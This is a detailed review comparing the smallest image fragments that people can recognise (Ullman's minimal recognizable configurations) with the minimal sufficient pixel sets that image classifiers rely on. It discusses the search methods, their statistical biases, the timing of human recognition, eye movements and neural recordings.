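# Comparing the smallest fragments that humans and models need to recognise something

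## What the test asks and what it assumes

People can recognise an object from a very small piece of a photograph, and a trained computer model can often still give the same answer when a researcher blanks out most of the picture. Researchers use methods from vision science and machine learning to compare the smallest pieces that are enough for each, to check whether people and models rely on the same evidence. They have done this mostly with still images, but also with text and video.

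In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) cut a photograph of an eagle into smaller and smaller crops and asked people to name what they saw. People could still name some crops that showed little more than the region around the head and eye. In a lecture on the work, Shimon Ullman estimated that such images need a resolution of about 15 to 20 pixels across.

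Computer models can classify images from much stranger fragments. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, one of which is "bird". They blanked out pixels for as long as a model gave the same answer. On average, models were still at least 99 percent confident with less than 5 percent of the pixels left. These pixels, around 50 out of 1,024, were scattered over the frame, and people find nothing meaningful in them. Carter and colleagues call a confident decision on such a fragment overinterpretation.

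The CIFAR-10 birds are different photographs from the eagle, but Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, ran a network on the eagle picture itself. The human crops centred on the head and wing, while the network's crops contained mostly background.

### From evidence to concept

If a model has learned the same concept as people, it should decide on evidence that people also find sufficient. The test therefore compares the smallest fragments that are enough for people with the smallest that are enough for the model. A mismatch counts against a shared concept, while a match means only that the test could have produced evidence against one and did not. Both interpretations are open to objection.

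Ullman and colleagues concluded in 2016 that human vision uses features and processes that the models of the time lacked. *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026), a study of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint, makes a similar argument. Human recognition fell sharply when critical cues were removed, especially the arrangement of hand and object, and the study concludes that high scores on full-resolution benchmarks do not imply human-like spatial reasoning. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) starts from the model instead, and suggests comparing models by how relevant people judge the patterns the models rely on, as well as by accuracy.

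### Classifiers, classes and confidence

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label, such as "bird", from a fixed list. Each label is a class. As Ullman explains, the developer supplies many images of a class without specifying what to look for, and the program adjusts its parameters to fit them. These images are the training set. The developer then measures accuracy on a separate test set. The CIFAR-10 dataset, for example, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

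Accuracy measures whether an answer is right, not why the model gave it. Carter and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that did well on its test data partly because of rulers in the photographs. Dermatologists had included a ruler when they already suspected cancer, so the ruler predicted the diagnosis in the test images too.

A classifier of this kind also gives each class a confidence between 0 and 1, and its answer is the class with the highest confidence. A confidence of 0.9 is the output of a single model, not a sign that nine out of ten observers agree. The highest confidence can be low. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows an image of a washbasin that a standard network classified correctly with confidence 0.6. The network also classified a very small subset of the image's pixels as "washbasin", with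 confidence 0.04, because every other class scored lower.

The researcher therefore has to decide what counts as keeping the answer. Kelly and Chockler's basic definition requires only that the class remains the top prediction. Both papers led by Carter require the confidence to stay above a set threshold. The washbasin fragment meets the first requirement but would fail the second at almost any threshold.

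### Sufficient, necessary, minimal, smallest

A fragment of an input is sufficient if it gets the same answer on its own as the whole input does. To test this in a model, researchers blank out everything else and check whether the answer stays the same. To test whether the fragment is necessary, they blank out only the fragment and check whether the answer changes.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give sufficiency its strictest form. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* the input and *S* a set of its features, such as pixels. *S* is sufficient if

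*f*(*x* on *S*, *z* everywhere else) = *f*(*x*) for every possible *z*.

The answer must stay the same whatever the image contains outside the fragment. Experiments on real image models usually try only one filling for the rest of the image, called the baseline fill, which may be grey, zeros or the average colour of the dataset.

Bassan and colleagues also use a small example, the rule "x1 or (x2 and x3)", to distinguish terms that people easily confuse. The rule could describe an imaginary eagle detector that outputs "eagle" if the head is visible, or if the wing and tail are both visible. In this example, the photograph shows all three parts.

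| Parts | Sufficient alone? | Minimal? | Smallest? | Does blanking them out change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, wing and tail remain |
| Wing and tail | Yes | Yes | No | No, the head remains |
| Head and wing | Yes | No, the head is enough | No | Yes |
| Wing | No | – | – | No |

The eagle's head is sufficient but not necessary, and no other single part is necessary either. A minimal fragment is a sufficient fragment that stops being sufficient under any further reduction the procedure allows. The wing and tail together are minimal, even though the picture contains a smaller sufficient fragment. Showing that a fragment is the smallest is much harder, because the claim covers every fragment in the input. Bassan and colleagues review results showing that finding the smallest sufficient set is computationally intractable for neural networks in general, so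 in practice most methods are designed to find a minimal one.

An input can have many minimal fragments. For example, a rule might answer "yes" when more than half of its 21 features are on. If an input has all of them on, any 11 form a minimal fragment. There are 352,716 such sets, all the same size, so even a search for the smallest would not single one out.

The phrase "any further reduction the procedure allows" also matters, because showing an image classifier more of a photograph can change its answer. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels sufficient for the label "ladybug". When they added no more than 20 further pixels from the same photograph, the label changed to "eft", a young newt, although the whole photograph was labelled "ladybug". Because a fragment can lose sufficiency and regain it as it grows, a search that removes one pixel at a time may stop at a fragment that still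 contains a smaller sufficient one.

### Why use fragments at all

A whole photograph usually holds more evidence than any observer needs. The eagle picture contains many overlapping crops, each of which people can name on its own. One system might use the head, another the outline of the wing, and a third the sky behind the bird, and all would answer correctly. Agreement on whole images is therefore weak evidence of agreement about what an eagle is. Slightly damaging the whole image does not help much, because the remaining features make up for a missing one and the answer stays the same whether or not that feature mattered.

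A minimal fragment holds just enough information for people to recognise what it shows. Ullman and colleagues argue that the role of a critical feature shows only at this level, since the same loss in the full image would have little effect. In one of their examples, 80 percent of viewers named a ship from a crop showing part of it, but none could name it from a slightly reduced version that lacks the pointed tip. Minimal fragments are also a demanding test for a model, because a model that misses some of the usable information no longer has enough and should fail.

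Models that agree on a whole image can have different minimal pixel sets. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, searched for these sets in one photograph using several models, all of which classified it as a seashell. For most of the models, the pixels clustered around the upper part of the shell. ResNet152's pixels were in a completely different region and had no overlap with the set from a model in the main cluster. Every search started from the same random seed, so the difference came from the models.

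Kelly and colleagues acknowledge a limit to that result. An image can contain several minimal sets, and they compared only the top-ranked one for each model, so ResNet152 might also have recognised the upper part of the shell. Carter and colleagues tested more directly whether one model could recognise another's fragments. They used one network to rank the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image by importance and kept only the top 5 percent. That network classified the reduced images with 94.8 percent accuracy. A second network of the same design, trained separately on the same data, reached 25.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

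By definition, a fragment is free of redundancy only for the system used to find it. A crop that is minimal for people might contain more evidence than a model needs, or none that the model can use. The comparison therefore needs both the fragments found with people and those found with models.

### The steps, and what each takes for granted

1. Choose the inputs. These should be inputs that people and the model both identify correctly when whole, or there is no shared answer to preserve. Ullman and colleagues began with ten greyscale images, each from a different class. For their test on people, Carter and colleagues sampled 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten per class, that their models had classified correctly and with high confidence. Any such choice assumes that the sample represents the class, and that the label covers the same things for both parties. A person who types "eagle" and a network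 whose closest class is "bird" are not quite doing the same task.

2. Find the human-minimal fragments, which the literature calls minimal recognizable configurations, or MIRCs. Researchers show a piece of the image to a group of people. If enough of them name it, other people get slightly smaller or blurrier versions, and so on until every reduced version fails. Those failed versions are the sub-minimal fragments. Nobody judges two versions of the same image, because, as Ullman points out, someone who has seen the larger piece will recognise the smaller one from that earlier exposure. The procedure thus assumes that different people are interchangeable. It also assumes that human evidence comes in rectangular windows, since these are the only shapes it tries.

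3. Find the model-minimal fragments, also known as sufficient input subsets or minimal sufficient pixel sets. A search program queries the model with many partly blanked copies of the input and narrows down what is enough. This assumes that the baseline fill is neutral. Carter and colleagues preferred the dataset average in their 2019 paper because filling with zeros affected predictions more. It assumes as well that the model treats a blanked image much as it treats a whole one, although Kelly and colleagues note that virtually every image their search creates is unlike the training data. Removal can mislead in text too. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an input in which the word "amazing" occurs twice. Either occurrence passes as a minimal sufficient subset, but the second does not reflect how the model reached its decision.

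4. Cross-test, which means giving the model the human-minimal fragments and giving people the model-minimal ones. Overlap cannot stand in for this step, since two systems may yield different fragments and still recognise each other's. The assumption is that both sides receive the same information in a form they can use. Ullman and colleagues enlarged every crop to 100 by 100 pixels for their viewers, and Srivastava and colleagues resized crops to the dimensions their networks require. If the format causes a failure, the failure is no evidence about concepts.

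5. Score the result. Common measures are the recognition rate, the overlap in position, and the recognition gap, which is the recognition rate of minimal fragments minus that of their sub-minimal versions. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* gives a worked case: if 90 percent of people name the smallest recognisable crop and 20 percent name the largest unrecognisable one, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. For people the rate counts individuals. For a single model it counts fragments whose confidence clears a threshold, and the researcher picks the threshold. Putting the two rates side by side assumes that they measure the same thing.

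6. Interpret the scores as evidence about concepts. This takes for granted that what suffices for a system in isolation reveals what it relies on when it has the whole input, and that two systems with the same concept would need the same evidence. Some researchers who compute such fragments stop short of this step. Kelly and Chockler use theirs to sort the pixels of an image by function, and do not claim that people will find them easier to interpret than other kinds of explanation.

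## Finding the smallest images people can recognise

Ullman and colleagues searched for human-minimal fragments in ten greyscale pictures, each 50 by 50 samples. The pictures showed a bicycle, a car, a horse, a ship, an eye, a man in a suit, a pair of glasses, an aeroplane, an eagle and a fly.

Ullman explains in the lecture that the number of samples in an image is the number of points needed to capture everything in it. Under the sampling theorem, this is twice the highest spatial frequency the image contains. Enlarging a picture smoothly on a screen adds pixels but no samples, so the researchers could show every fragment at the same size and still know how much information it held.

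### Cutting a picture down

The search works on square patches, starting with the whole picture. If at least half of the people who see a patch name it correctly, the researchers make five reduced versions, called its descendants. Four are crops that each keep a different corner and are 20 percent smaller in width and height. The fifth shows the whole patch at 20 percent lower resolution. A patch of 50 by 50 samples therefore has five descendants of 40 by 40.

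New viewers try to name each descendant, and if at least 50 percent of them succeed, that descendant gets five descendants of its own. A patch is minimal when at least 50 percent of its viewers can name it but none of its five descendants reaches that rate.

Repeated cropping leaves a small region with its detail intact, while repeated blurring leaves a coarse version of the whole object. Ullman's eagle has minimal fragments of both kinds, including some that show almost the entire bird at low resolution.

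In the lecture, Ullman illustrates the procedure with a step from 50 samples per side to 48, but the step in the paper is from 50 to 40. The paper's abstract calls the reduction that destroys recognition "a minute change", and the two versions do look very similar, but shortening each side by a fifth removes 36 percent of the samples. With finer steps, the search would find slightly smaller fragments, and each step would probably reduce recognition less.

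The full tree of patches would be far too large to test. With five descendants per patch, a single picture has 3,125 branches at the fifth level. Some branches lead to the same patch, because cropping then blurring gives the same result as blurring then cropping, but ten pictures would still produce many thousands of patches. Ullman and colleagues tested only 3,553 in all, because they abandoned a branch as soon as a patch failed.

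This shortcut assumes that recognition is monotonic, meaning that if people cannot recognise a patch, they will not recognise any reduced version of it either. The assumption is plausible for people, since the reduced version contains nothing that the larger one lacks, but it could still fail if a crop removed a misleading piece of background. Classifiers can violate it, as in Kelly and Chockler's ladybug example.

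In the horse picture, each step down the tree reduces the width of the patch, from 50 samples to 40, then 32, 26, 20, 16 and 13. One branch stops at a patch that 93 percent of viewers named. All five of its descendants fell below 50 percent, so the patch is minimal. The blurred descendant covers the same part of the horse, but only 3 percent of viewers named it. About 30 people saw each version, so roughly 28 recognised the horse in the minimal patch and one did in the blurred one. Ullman's teaching slides, *Minimal Images Class*, show two more pairs in which recognition falls nearly as much, from 88 percent to 14 in one and from 88 to 16 in the other.

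### Why the search needed 14,000 people

Ullman and colleagues recruited about 14,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one patch from each of the ten pictures and took part only once, to rule out recognition from memory.

A later laboratory study indicates how large this memory effect can be. In *Oculo-retinal dynamics can explain the perception of minimal recognizable configurations*, Gruber, Ullman and Ahissar (2021) showed 20 people a minimal and a sub-minimal version of each picture, in separate sessions. Participants recognised a picture in about 52 percent of trials the first time they saw it, averaged over the two versions. The study's totals imply that they recognised almost three quarters the second time, after they had seen the other version. Gruber and colleagues therefore used only the first viewings to calculate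 recognition rates.

Because of this rule, the search needs many viewers. Showing each of the 3,553 patches to 30 people requires about 107,000 answers, and each person can give only ten, one for each picture.

Even with 30 viewers, a patch near the 50 percent criterion can be misclassified. Suppose 60 percent of the population could name a patch. A random group of 30 would still score it below half about one time in ten. The search would then abandon that branch and might wrongly record the patch it came from as minimal. Anyone repeating the procedure would do well to retest patches that score close to 50 percent.

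Online workers may also answer without really looking, so the researchers included catch images, which are so easy that anyone paying attention can name them. Without this check, careless answers would make fragments seem harder to recognise than they are.

### What counts as a correct answer

Viewers could give any name they liked, so a blind guess would almost never be right. If they had chosen from a list of the ten classes, they could have been right one time in ten by guessing. A list can also give hints, because a blur that means nothing on its own may start to look like a horse once "horse" is among the options.

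The drawback is that someone has to decide which answers are close enough. Ullman and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, to score near-synonyms. In a follow-up with the same pictures, *What Takes the Brain so Long*, Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020) accepted a word if it shared a direct parent with the correct one in WordNet, or a common ancestor two levels up. "Bee" therefore counted as correct for the fly, but "spider" did not.

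Benoni and colleagues also accepted the name of a visible part, such as "wheel" for the bicycle or "tie" for the suit. This is generous, because a person who says "wheel" may have recognised only the wheel. When researchers compare people with a classifier, they have to score the model's labels just as generously, or the same answer, such as "bee", will count as right for a person and wrong for the model.

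There is good evidence that people who name the object correctly do see it and aren't just guessing luckily. Participants in the same follow-up rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7, averaging about 5 when they were right and 2.8 when they offered a wrong interpretation. Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017), in *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images*, asked people to label what they saw inside minimal fragments. On average, people consistently identified eight elements per fragment, such as an ear or the knot of a tie. Some are tiny; the horse's eye, for example, may take up only one or two pixels.

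### Time to look

The original search set no limit on viewing time, which strongly affects the results. Benoni and colleagues took one minimal fragment from each of the ten pictures and showed them to 332 students for different lengths of time. In some conditions, a mask made by scrambling the fragment appeared immediately afterwards to cut the viewing short. When the mask appeared after 200 milliseconds, students named 18 percent of the fragments. They named 60 percent when it appeared after two seconds, and 69 percent with unlimited time.

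Students still named 99 percent of whole pictures when these were shown for 200 milliseconds and then masked. Under the same conditions, recognition of patches one step larger than minimal fell to 34 percent, from 93 percent with unlimited time. A search with a 200-millisecond limit would therefore have stopped at larger patches and suggested that people need considerably more of the image.

Freedom to move the eyes may also affect recognition. Gruber and colleagues prevented viewers from scanning the minimal fragments in two pilot sessions with five people each. One group stared at a central cross, and the other saw an image that moved with their eyes. Recognition was about 30 percent in both groups. But Benoni and colleagues also told their students to focus on a central mark, and they still reached 59 percent in two seconds without a mask. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain,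 and it is safer to let people look freely.

### What the search found

The ten pictures contained an average of 15.1 ± 7.6 minimal fragments each, or about 150 in total. Ullman's slides give an average of 16.9, but the paper's figure is the one to cite. The fragments measured 14.92 ± 5.2 samples across, so a typical one holds about 220 samples, less than a tenth of the 2,500 in the starting picture, and lies five or six steps down the tree. Ullman says in the lecture that pictures related to people seem to contain especially many minimal fragments.

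For each minimal fragment, Ullman and colleagues also measured the largest drop in recognition rate, from the fragment to its least recognised descendant. The drop averaged 0.57 ± 0.11, so the share of viewers who recognised the image typically fell by more than 50 percentage points in one step. Researchers disagree about what causes such a steep drop.

The choice of descendant affects this number a great deal. If 90 percent of people name a fragment, and 40, 35, 30, 20 and 10 percent name its five descendants, the drop to the worst descendant is 0.80. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* uses the drop to the best descendant, which here would be 0.50. Results from the two methods are not directly comparable. Papers also quote a human gap of 0.71, which comes from the part of the 2016 study that compared people with computer models.

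According to Ullman and colleagues, the results are not sensitive to the choice of 50 percent as the criterion. The steep drops help to explain this. If a patch scores 93 percent and its descendants score next to nothing, it counts as minimal whether the criterion is 30, 50 or 70 percent. The choice matters more for pairs with a smaller drop.

The recognition rates were also consistent between groups of people. Rates from two halves of the viewers correlated at 0.91, and rates from a laboratory repeat of the experiment correlated with the online ones at 0.84.

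The search selects patches that scored above the criterion and whose descendants all scored below it, so it favours patches that scored high by chance and descendants that scored low by chance. This exaggerates the drop between them to some degree. The two follow-ups tested the already chosen fragments on new viewers, so their rates are free of this bias.

| Version of the picture | Online, no time limit (Benoni and colleagues) | Laboratory, no time limit (Benoni and colleagues) | Laboratory, 3 seconds (Gruber and colleagues) |
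|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | – | 100% | 100% |
| One step above minimal | 95% | 93% | – |
| Minimal | 80% | 69% | 80% |
| Sub-minimal | – | – | 24% |

In the study by Gruber and colleagues, the difference in recognition between minimal and sub-minimal versions was 56 percentage points, almost the same as the original average, and it exceeded 50 points for nine of the ten pairs. The drop in recognition is therefore real, at least for these fragments.

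Recognition rates for individual fragments are less stable than the averages. In the laboratory, with unlimited time, Benoni and colleagues found rates of 91 percent for the glasses fragment, 54 for the ship, 51 for the horse and 46 for the suit. The suit fragment would have failed the 50 percent criterion with these viewers. Benoni and colleagues suggest that online workers may score higher, or that the fixed image size in the laboratory was not ideal. Either way, researchers who borrow published fragments should recheck them with their own viewers.

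Ullman also concludes from the steep drops that people must share very similar representations. If each person relied on different features, people would lose the object at different steps, and the recognition rate would decline gradually. Instead, most people lose it at the same step. Ullman finds this similarity surprising, given how differently people have experienced horses or battleships. The argument supports pooling answers from different people, which the search requires. It is weaker for fragments with a moderate drop, where a sizeable minority either fails on the minimal version or still succeeds on the reduced one.

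### What the search cannot find

*On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) describes the human fragments as locally minimal. A fragment counts as minimal because five particular reductions of it fail the recognition test, and nobody tested any others. A crop of 10 percent or a narrow strip from the middle of the fragment might have passed.

Every patch is also a single square window, so the search cannot separate the outline of a wing from the sky behind it, or show an eagle's head and tail without the body between them. It also cannot find scattered pixels like those that kept Carter and colleagues' classifiers confident. People might well fail to recognise anything from such pixels, but this search does not test that.

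For the same reason, people may not need every sample inside a minimal fragment. Cropping affects a whole edge and blurring affects the whole patch, so neither removes a single point from the interior. Ben-Yosef and colleagues tried more precise changes, such as recolouring up to four pixels to match their neighbours. Many of these changes reduced recognition significantly, which shows that some details matter a great deal. It is unknown how many of the other samples people could do without.

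The search also left out fragments derived from a failed patch, because of the monotonicity assumption. It missed anything that depends on colour or fine detail, because the starting pictures were grey and only 50 samples across. For instance, it did not include a close view of an eagle's feathers, although people might recognise a bird from it.

These gaps affect any comparison with a model. If a model's minimal fragment is a scatter of pixels and the human one is a square crop, part of the difference comes from the search methods. Their sizes are not comparable either, because a search that can delete single pixels has many more ways to shrink a fragment than one that can only crop and blur.

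### How far ten pictures go

The 2016 study used thousands of people but only ten pictures, one per class, so we cannot tell whether its findings about the eagle picture apply to eagles in general. The smallest recognisable fragments might be larger or more numerous in another photograph, such as one with the bird perched or facing away. The follow-ups by Benoni, Gruber and their colleagues do not help with this, because they tested new people on the same ten objects.

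Some evidence goes beyond the original pictures. To prepare a test for computer models, Ullman's group collected patches from other images that resembled the minimal ones, such as the tails of other aeroplanes. They tested about 60 of these, with 30 viewers each, and confirmed that people recognised the patches but not reduced versions of them. The same type of fragment can therefore be minimal in different members of a class. But the researchers chose these patches because they resembled known fragments, so the test does not show what a new search of those images would have found.

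Researchers have since produced minimal images of other subjects. *A model for interpreting social interactions in local image regions* (2017) describes a Mechanical Turk search for the smallest regions in which people can recognise the type of interaction. An image usually had several such regions, containing different body parts, and small reductions again caused large drops in recognition. Holzinger, Ullman and colleagues used minimal images of faces, objects and places in a brain-scanning study, *Minimal recognizable configurations elicit category-selective responses in higher order visual cortex*. Ullman and two colleagues have also adapted the search to video.

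A larger set of still images would not necessarily need many more people. The ten pictures averaged about 355 patches each, so a single picture needs about 10,700 viewers if 30 people see each patch and nobody sees two patches of the same picture. Those viewers could also judge one patch from each of fifty other pictures. Each added picture would require more answers, but the number of people needed would depend mainly on the picture with the most patches. The pictures would have to be different enough that recognising one did not help viewers recognise another, which is harder when several come from the same class.

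## Why human recognition drops so sharply

Part of the steep drop in recognition between minimal and sub-minimal fragments comes from how researchers select and measure them. To explain the rest, researchers have looked at what people know about the parts of objects and how the eyes sample a picture.

### How much the method adds

Ullman and colleagues report an average drop of 0.57. This average uses only the largest of the five drops measured for each fragment, and the largest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

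If 24 people judge a patch that half the population can name, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.10, which is roughly how far it typically lands from the true rate. With 30 people, the standard error is 0.09. Even if all five descendants are equally hard, one will score lowest by luck, on average 1.16 standard errors below its true rate. This makes the largest measured drop about 0.12 too large. The excess falls to about 0.06 if only one person in ten can name the descendants, because measured rates vary less near zero.

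The search's bias towards lucky patches and unlucky descendants adds to this. The table illustrates the combined size of the two effects. It shows what the search would report for two patches if recognition really declined smoothly, by 0.1 at every step, and 24 people judged each patch.

| True rate of the patch | True rate of each descendant | Average score of the patch, if it passes | Average score of the lowest descendant, if all five fail | Apparent drop |
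|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Patches with a true rate of 0.6 hardly matter, because their five descendants would all fail only about one time in 80. The search would therefore show a drop of about 0.33 where the true drop is 0.1, but the reported drop is much larger, at 0.57. Chance on such a curve also could not plausibly produce a drop as steep as the one for the horse, from 93 percent to 3 percent.

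The figure of 0.71 needs more caution because Ullman and colleagues used only pairs in which more than 65 percent of viewers named the minimal fragment and fewer than 20 percent named the sub-minimal one, so every pair had a gap above 0.45. Holzinger and colleagues nevertheless quote 0.71 as the average drop for minimal fragments in general.

Gruber and colleagues picked sub-minimal versions that people had originally recognised at least 50 percent less often than the minimal ones. Testing new viewers removes the effect of luck, but not the effect of choosing pairs with steep drops on purpose, so the results cannot show how common such drops are.

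### Losing a part

*Full interpretation of minimal images* (Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman, 2017) proposes that people recognise a minimal fragment by working out what its parts are and how they fit together. Viewers who recognised a fragment could also name parts inside it. A minimal fragment contains only just enough information to be recognised, so losing one part, or one relation between parts, can make the whole interpretation fail, which would explain why recognition drops sharply rather than gradually.

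The researchers compared minimal fragments with their sub-minimal versions to find out which losses matter. In one pair, the reduced version lacks the left edge of the man's tie. In another, the two outlines of the horse's muzzle no longer connect. The researchers kept a part or relation as a candidate if it was also lost in at least three other pairs. They then added each candidate to a computer model and kept those that improved its performance. They found further relations by examining images of other things that computer models mistook for the object.

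The finished model interprets an image in five steps:

1. A standard classifier proposes a region and a class, such as "horse head".
2. The program looks for edges and collects several candidates for each expected part. A part may be a point, such as the eye, a contour, such as the edge of the mane, or a small region, such as the ear.
3. It combines the candidates into possible arrangements. For each arrangement it computes relations, such as whether two contours connect or run parallel, or whether a point lies inside a region.
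4. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, scores how well each arrangement matches what it learned from labelled examples.
5. The program returns the best arrangement and its score. A low score counts against the proposed class.

Ben-Yosef and colleagues trained the model on 120 labelled examples of each type of fragment and 25,000 images of other things. They then tested it on 12 minimal and 20 sub-minimal images each of new horse heads and men in suits. They set the model's threshold so that it accepted about the same share of minimal images as people did. The gap in recognition rate between minimal and sub-minimal images was 0.75 for both people and the model on horse heads, and 0.74 for people and 0.76 for the model on suits. A conventional network had much smaller gaps of 0.20 on horse heads and 0.37 on suits.

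The close match is partly luck, because a single minimal image changes the model's gap by 8 points and a single sub-minimal image changes it by 5. The researchers had also chosen the relations partly by comparing pairs of this kind, so the model was likely to respond to such losses. The test shows that an interpretation process can produce a drop as large as the human one, but not that people use the same process. The model is also worse than people at finding the parts. Ben-Yosef and colleagues found that its parts overlapped with those a person had marked by 0.62 on average, where 1 is perfect overlap, compared with 0.78 between two people.

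Stronger evidence comes from experiments that removed one relation and tested people again. The researchers redrew fragments as simple sketches that people could still recognise, then altered a single feature. Removing the sharp corners at the knot of the tie reduced recognition by an average of 41 percentage points over five pairs of images. In another example, recolouring three or four pixels to remove a dark point reduced recognition from 67 percent to 32 percent. The sketches are the better test because viewers saw a sketch both with and without the feature. A useful control for the recoloured images would be to change the same number of pixels where the model predicts no loss.

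The most useful relations differ from class to class. For a bicycle, it helps to know whether the tubes are parallel, and for a suit, whether the edge of the tie ends at the knot. Checking every relation for every possible object would be wasteful, so Ben-Yosef and colleagues suggest that people recognise minimal fragments in two stages. People first make a fast guess at what the object might be, then look for the parts that such an object should have in a slower "top-down" stage. If so, people should need longer to recognise a minimal fragment than a whole object.

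### Recognition that takes seconds

People need longer to recognise minimal fragments than whole pictures. Benoni and colleagues found that students named 73 percent of whole pictures after seeing them for only 50 milliseconds, even with a mask straight afterwards. The students named none of the minimal fragments at 50 milliseconds and 3 percent at 100 milliseconds. The table shows recognition rates at longer exposures, with a mask in every column except the last.

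| Minimal fragment | 200 ms | 500 ms | 1 s | 2 s | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 31% | 86% | 94% | 94% | 83% |
| Eye | 47% | 76% | 78% | 91% | 86% |
| Glasses | 13% | 49% | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Horse | 0% | 16% | 38% | 25% | 51% |
| Ship | 9% | 14% | 19% | 22% | 54% |
| Average of all ten | 18% | 45% | 50% | 60% | 69% |

Each column comes from a different group of 32 to 37 students, so small reversals, such as the drop in recognition of the horse from 38 percent to 25, may be due to chance. The differences between fragments are much larger. Most students recognised the car within half a second, while the ship was still hard to recognise after two seconds. The claim that recognition takes seconds is therefore true of only some minimal fragments.

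Viewing time also differs from thinking time. Students named 45 percent of the fragments after seeing them for 200 milliseconds without a mask, the same share as after 500 milliseconds with a mask. They could take as long as they liked to answer, and the visual system can hold on to an image for a while after it disappears.

Benoni and colleagues favour the top-down explanation and argue against three others. They think eye movements are unlikely to play a major role because the fragments were small and in the centre of view. They also doubt that people were slowly accumulating evidence for a decision, because the usual models of that process deal with choices between two options, while here the image did not change and there were thousands of possible answers. Finally, they argue that people did not have to fill in hidden regions, because nothing covered the fragments.

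These arguments make the alternatives less likely but do not rule them out. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) lists evidence accumulation, feedback within the brain and eye movements as possible reasons why people need extra time to recognise a different kind of difficult image. Slow recognition is consistent with all three.

The timing experiment also does not explain the drop, because it did not include sub-minimal fragments. More time helps people recognise a minimal fragment, but most viewers in the original search failed on the sub-minimal ones even without a time limit.

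### Moving the eyes

People's eyes are never completely still. They jump from point to point in movements called saccades, and drift slightly during the fixations between jumps, so even a still picture produces a changing signal in the retina. Gruber and colleagues suggest that recognition depends on this signal, and therefore on how a person's eyes happen to move over the fragment.

Participants viewed minimal and sub-minimal fragments in three-second trials while their eye movements were recorded. They recognised the object in 251 trials and failed in 149. They made saccades at a similar rate in both cases, but their eyes drifted faster when recognition failed.

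The researchers then simulated a patch of retina with 400 by 400 cells and moved it over each picture along the recorded path of the eye. They trained a classifier to predict from the simulated signal whether the person had recognised the object. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, when it used the fourth fixation, about 2.5 seconds into the trial.

Several controls suggest that the result depends on the combination of picture and eye movement. Eye speed alone predicted nothing. The classifier performed at chance when the researchers combined the eye movements from one trial with the picture from another, and also when it was given only single snapshots of the retinal signal.

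Even so, 81 percent is the best of many results. The classifier did worse on the other fixations and fell to chance on some. When the researchers summarised the retinal signal in another way, accuracy reached only 61 percent on the first fixation and 56 percent on the fourth. It is also unclear whether steadier eyes help people recognise an object or whether people hold their eyes steadier once they have recognised it.

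The evidence from preventing eye movements is mixed. Gruber and colleagues found much lower recognition than Benoni and colleagues, who told students to look at a central mark. Both studies showed fragments three degrees across, so size cannot explain the difference. Benoni and colleagues mention a chinrest but no eye tracker, so their students may have moved their eyes despite the instruction.

There is independent evidence that small eye movements can improve vision. *Fixational eye movements as active sensation for high visual acuity* (Nghiem, Witten and colleagues, 2025) studies when they help and when they harm the perception of fine detail. Any benefit for fine detail may not carry over to minimal fragments, which contain none. A fragment has about 15 samples spread over three degrees, so each sample is some 24 times as wide as the spacing between the central cells in Gruber and colleagues'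 simulated retina.

### Recordings from the brain

Holzinger and colleagues scanned 18 people with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Participants saw minimal, sub-minimal and scrambled images of faces, objects and places, but nobody saw both the minimal and sub-minimal versions of the same thing. Early visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process signals from the eyes, responded no more strongly to either type of fragment than to scrambled images. Higher visual areas responded more to minimal fragments than to sub-minimal ones. The minimal and sub-minimal fragments did not differ significantly in contrast or in four other simple image measures.

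This suggests that the important difference arises after the first stages of vision, which fits the interpretation account better than the eye account. The evidence is not decisive, because functional MRI is too slow to detect the rapid changes that Gruber and colleagues simulated.

Sub-minimal fragments also activated the areas specialised for their category, so a reduced face still produced extra activity in face areas. This would be expected if a first pass detects a possible face and a later check fails, but participants may instead have recognised some of the sub-minimal images.

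Electrodes inside the brain measure timing much more precisely. In *Neural correlates of minimal recognizable configurations in the human brain*, Casile, Cordier and colleagues recorded from 12 patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their epilepsy. Responses to minimal and sub-minimal images differed at 58 electrodes in the frontal lobe and 48 in the temporal lobe, which contains areas important for recognising objects. They differed at only 11 in the occipital lobe, which includes early visual cortex.

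In the six patients with enough electrodes in both frontal and temporal areas, the influence from frontal to temporal areas was stronger at first, typically from 96 milliseconds after a minimal image appeared. The influence from temporal to frontal areas became stronger at around 312 milliseconds. With sub-minimal images, the researchers found only the influence from temporal to frontal areas. They conclude that the frontal lobe helps recognition by sending top-down signals about what the object might be.

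The early frontal influence may partly reflect expectation. Patients saw each minimal image ten times, always after the sub-minimal version, so on most trials they already knew what was coming. The influence also began before the typical visual response in the occipital lobe, which started at 152 milliseconds. The main analysis stopped at 550 milliseconds, so it missed any later activity, and some fragments take seconds to recognise.

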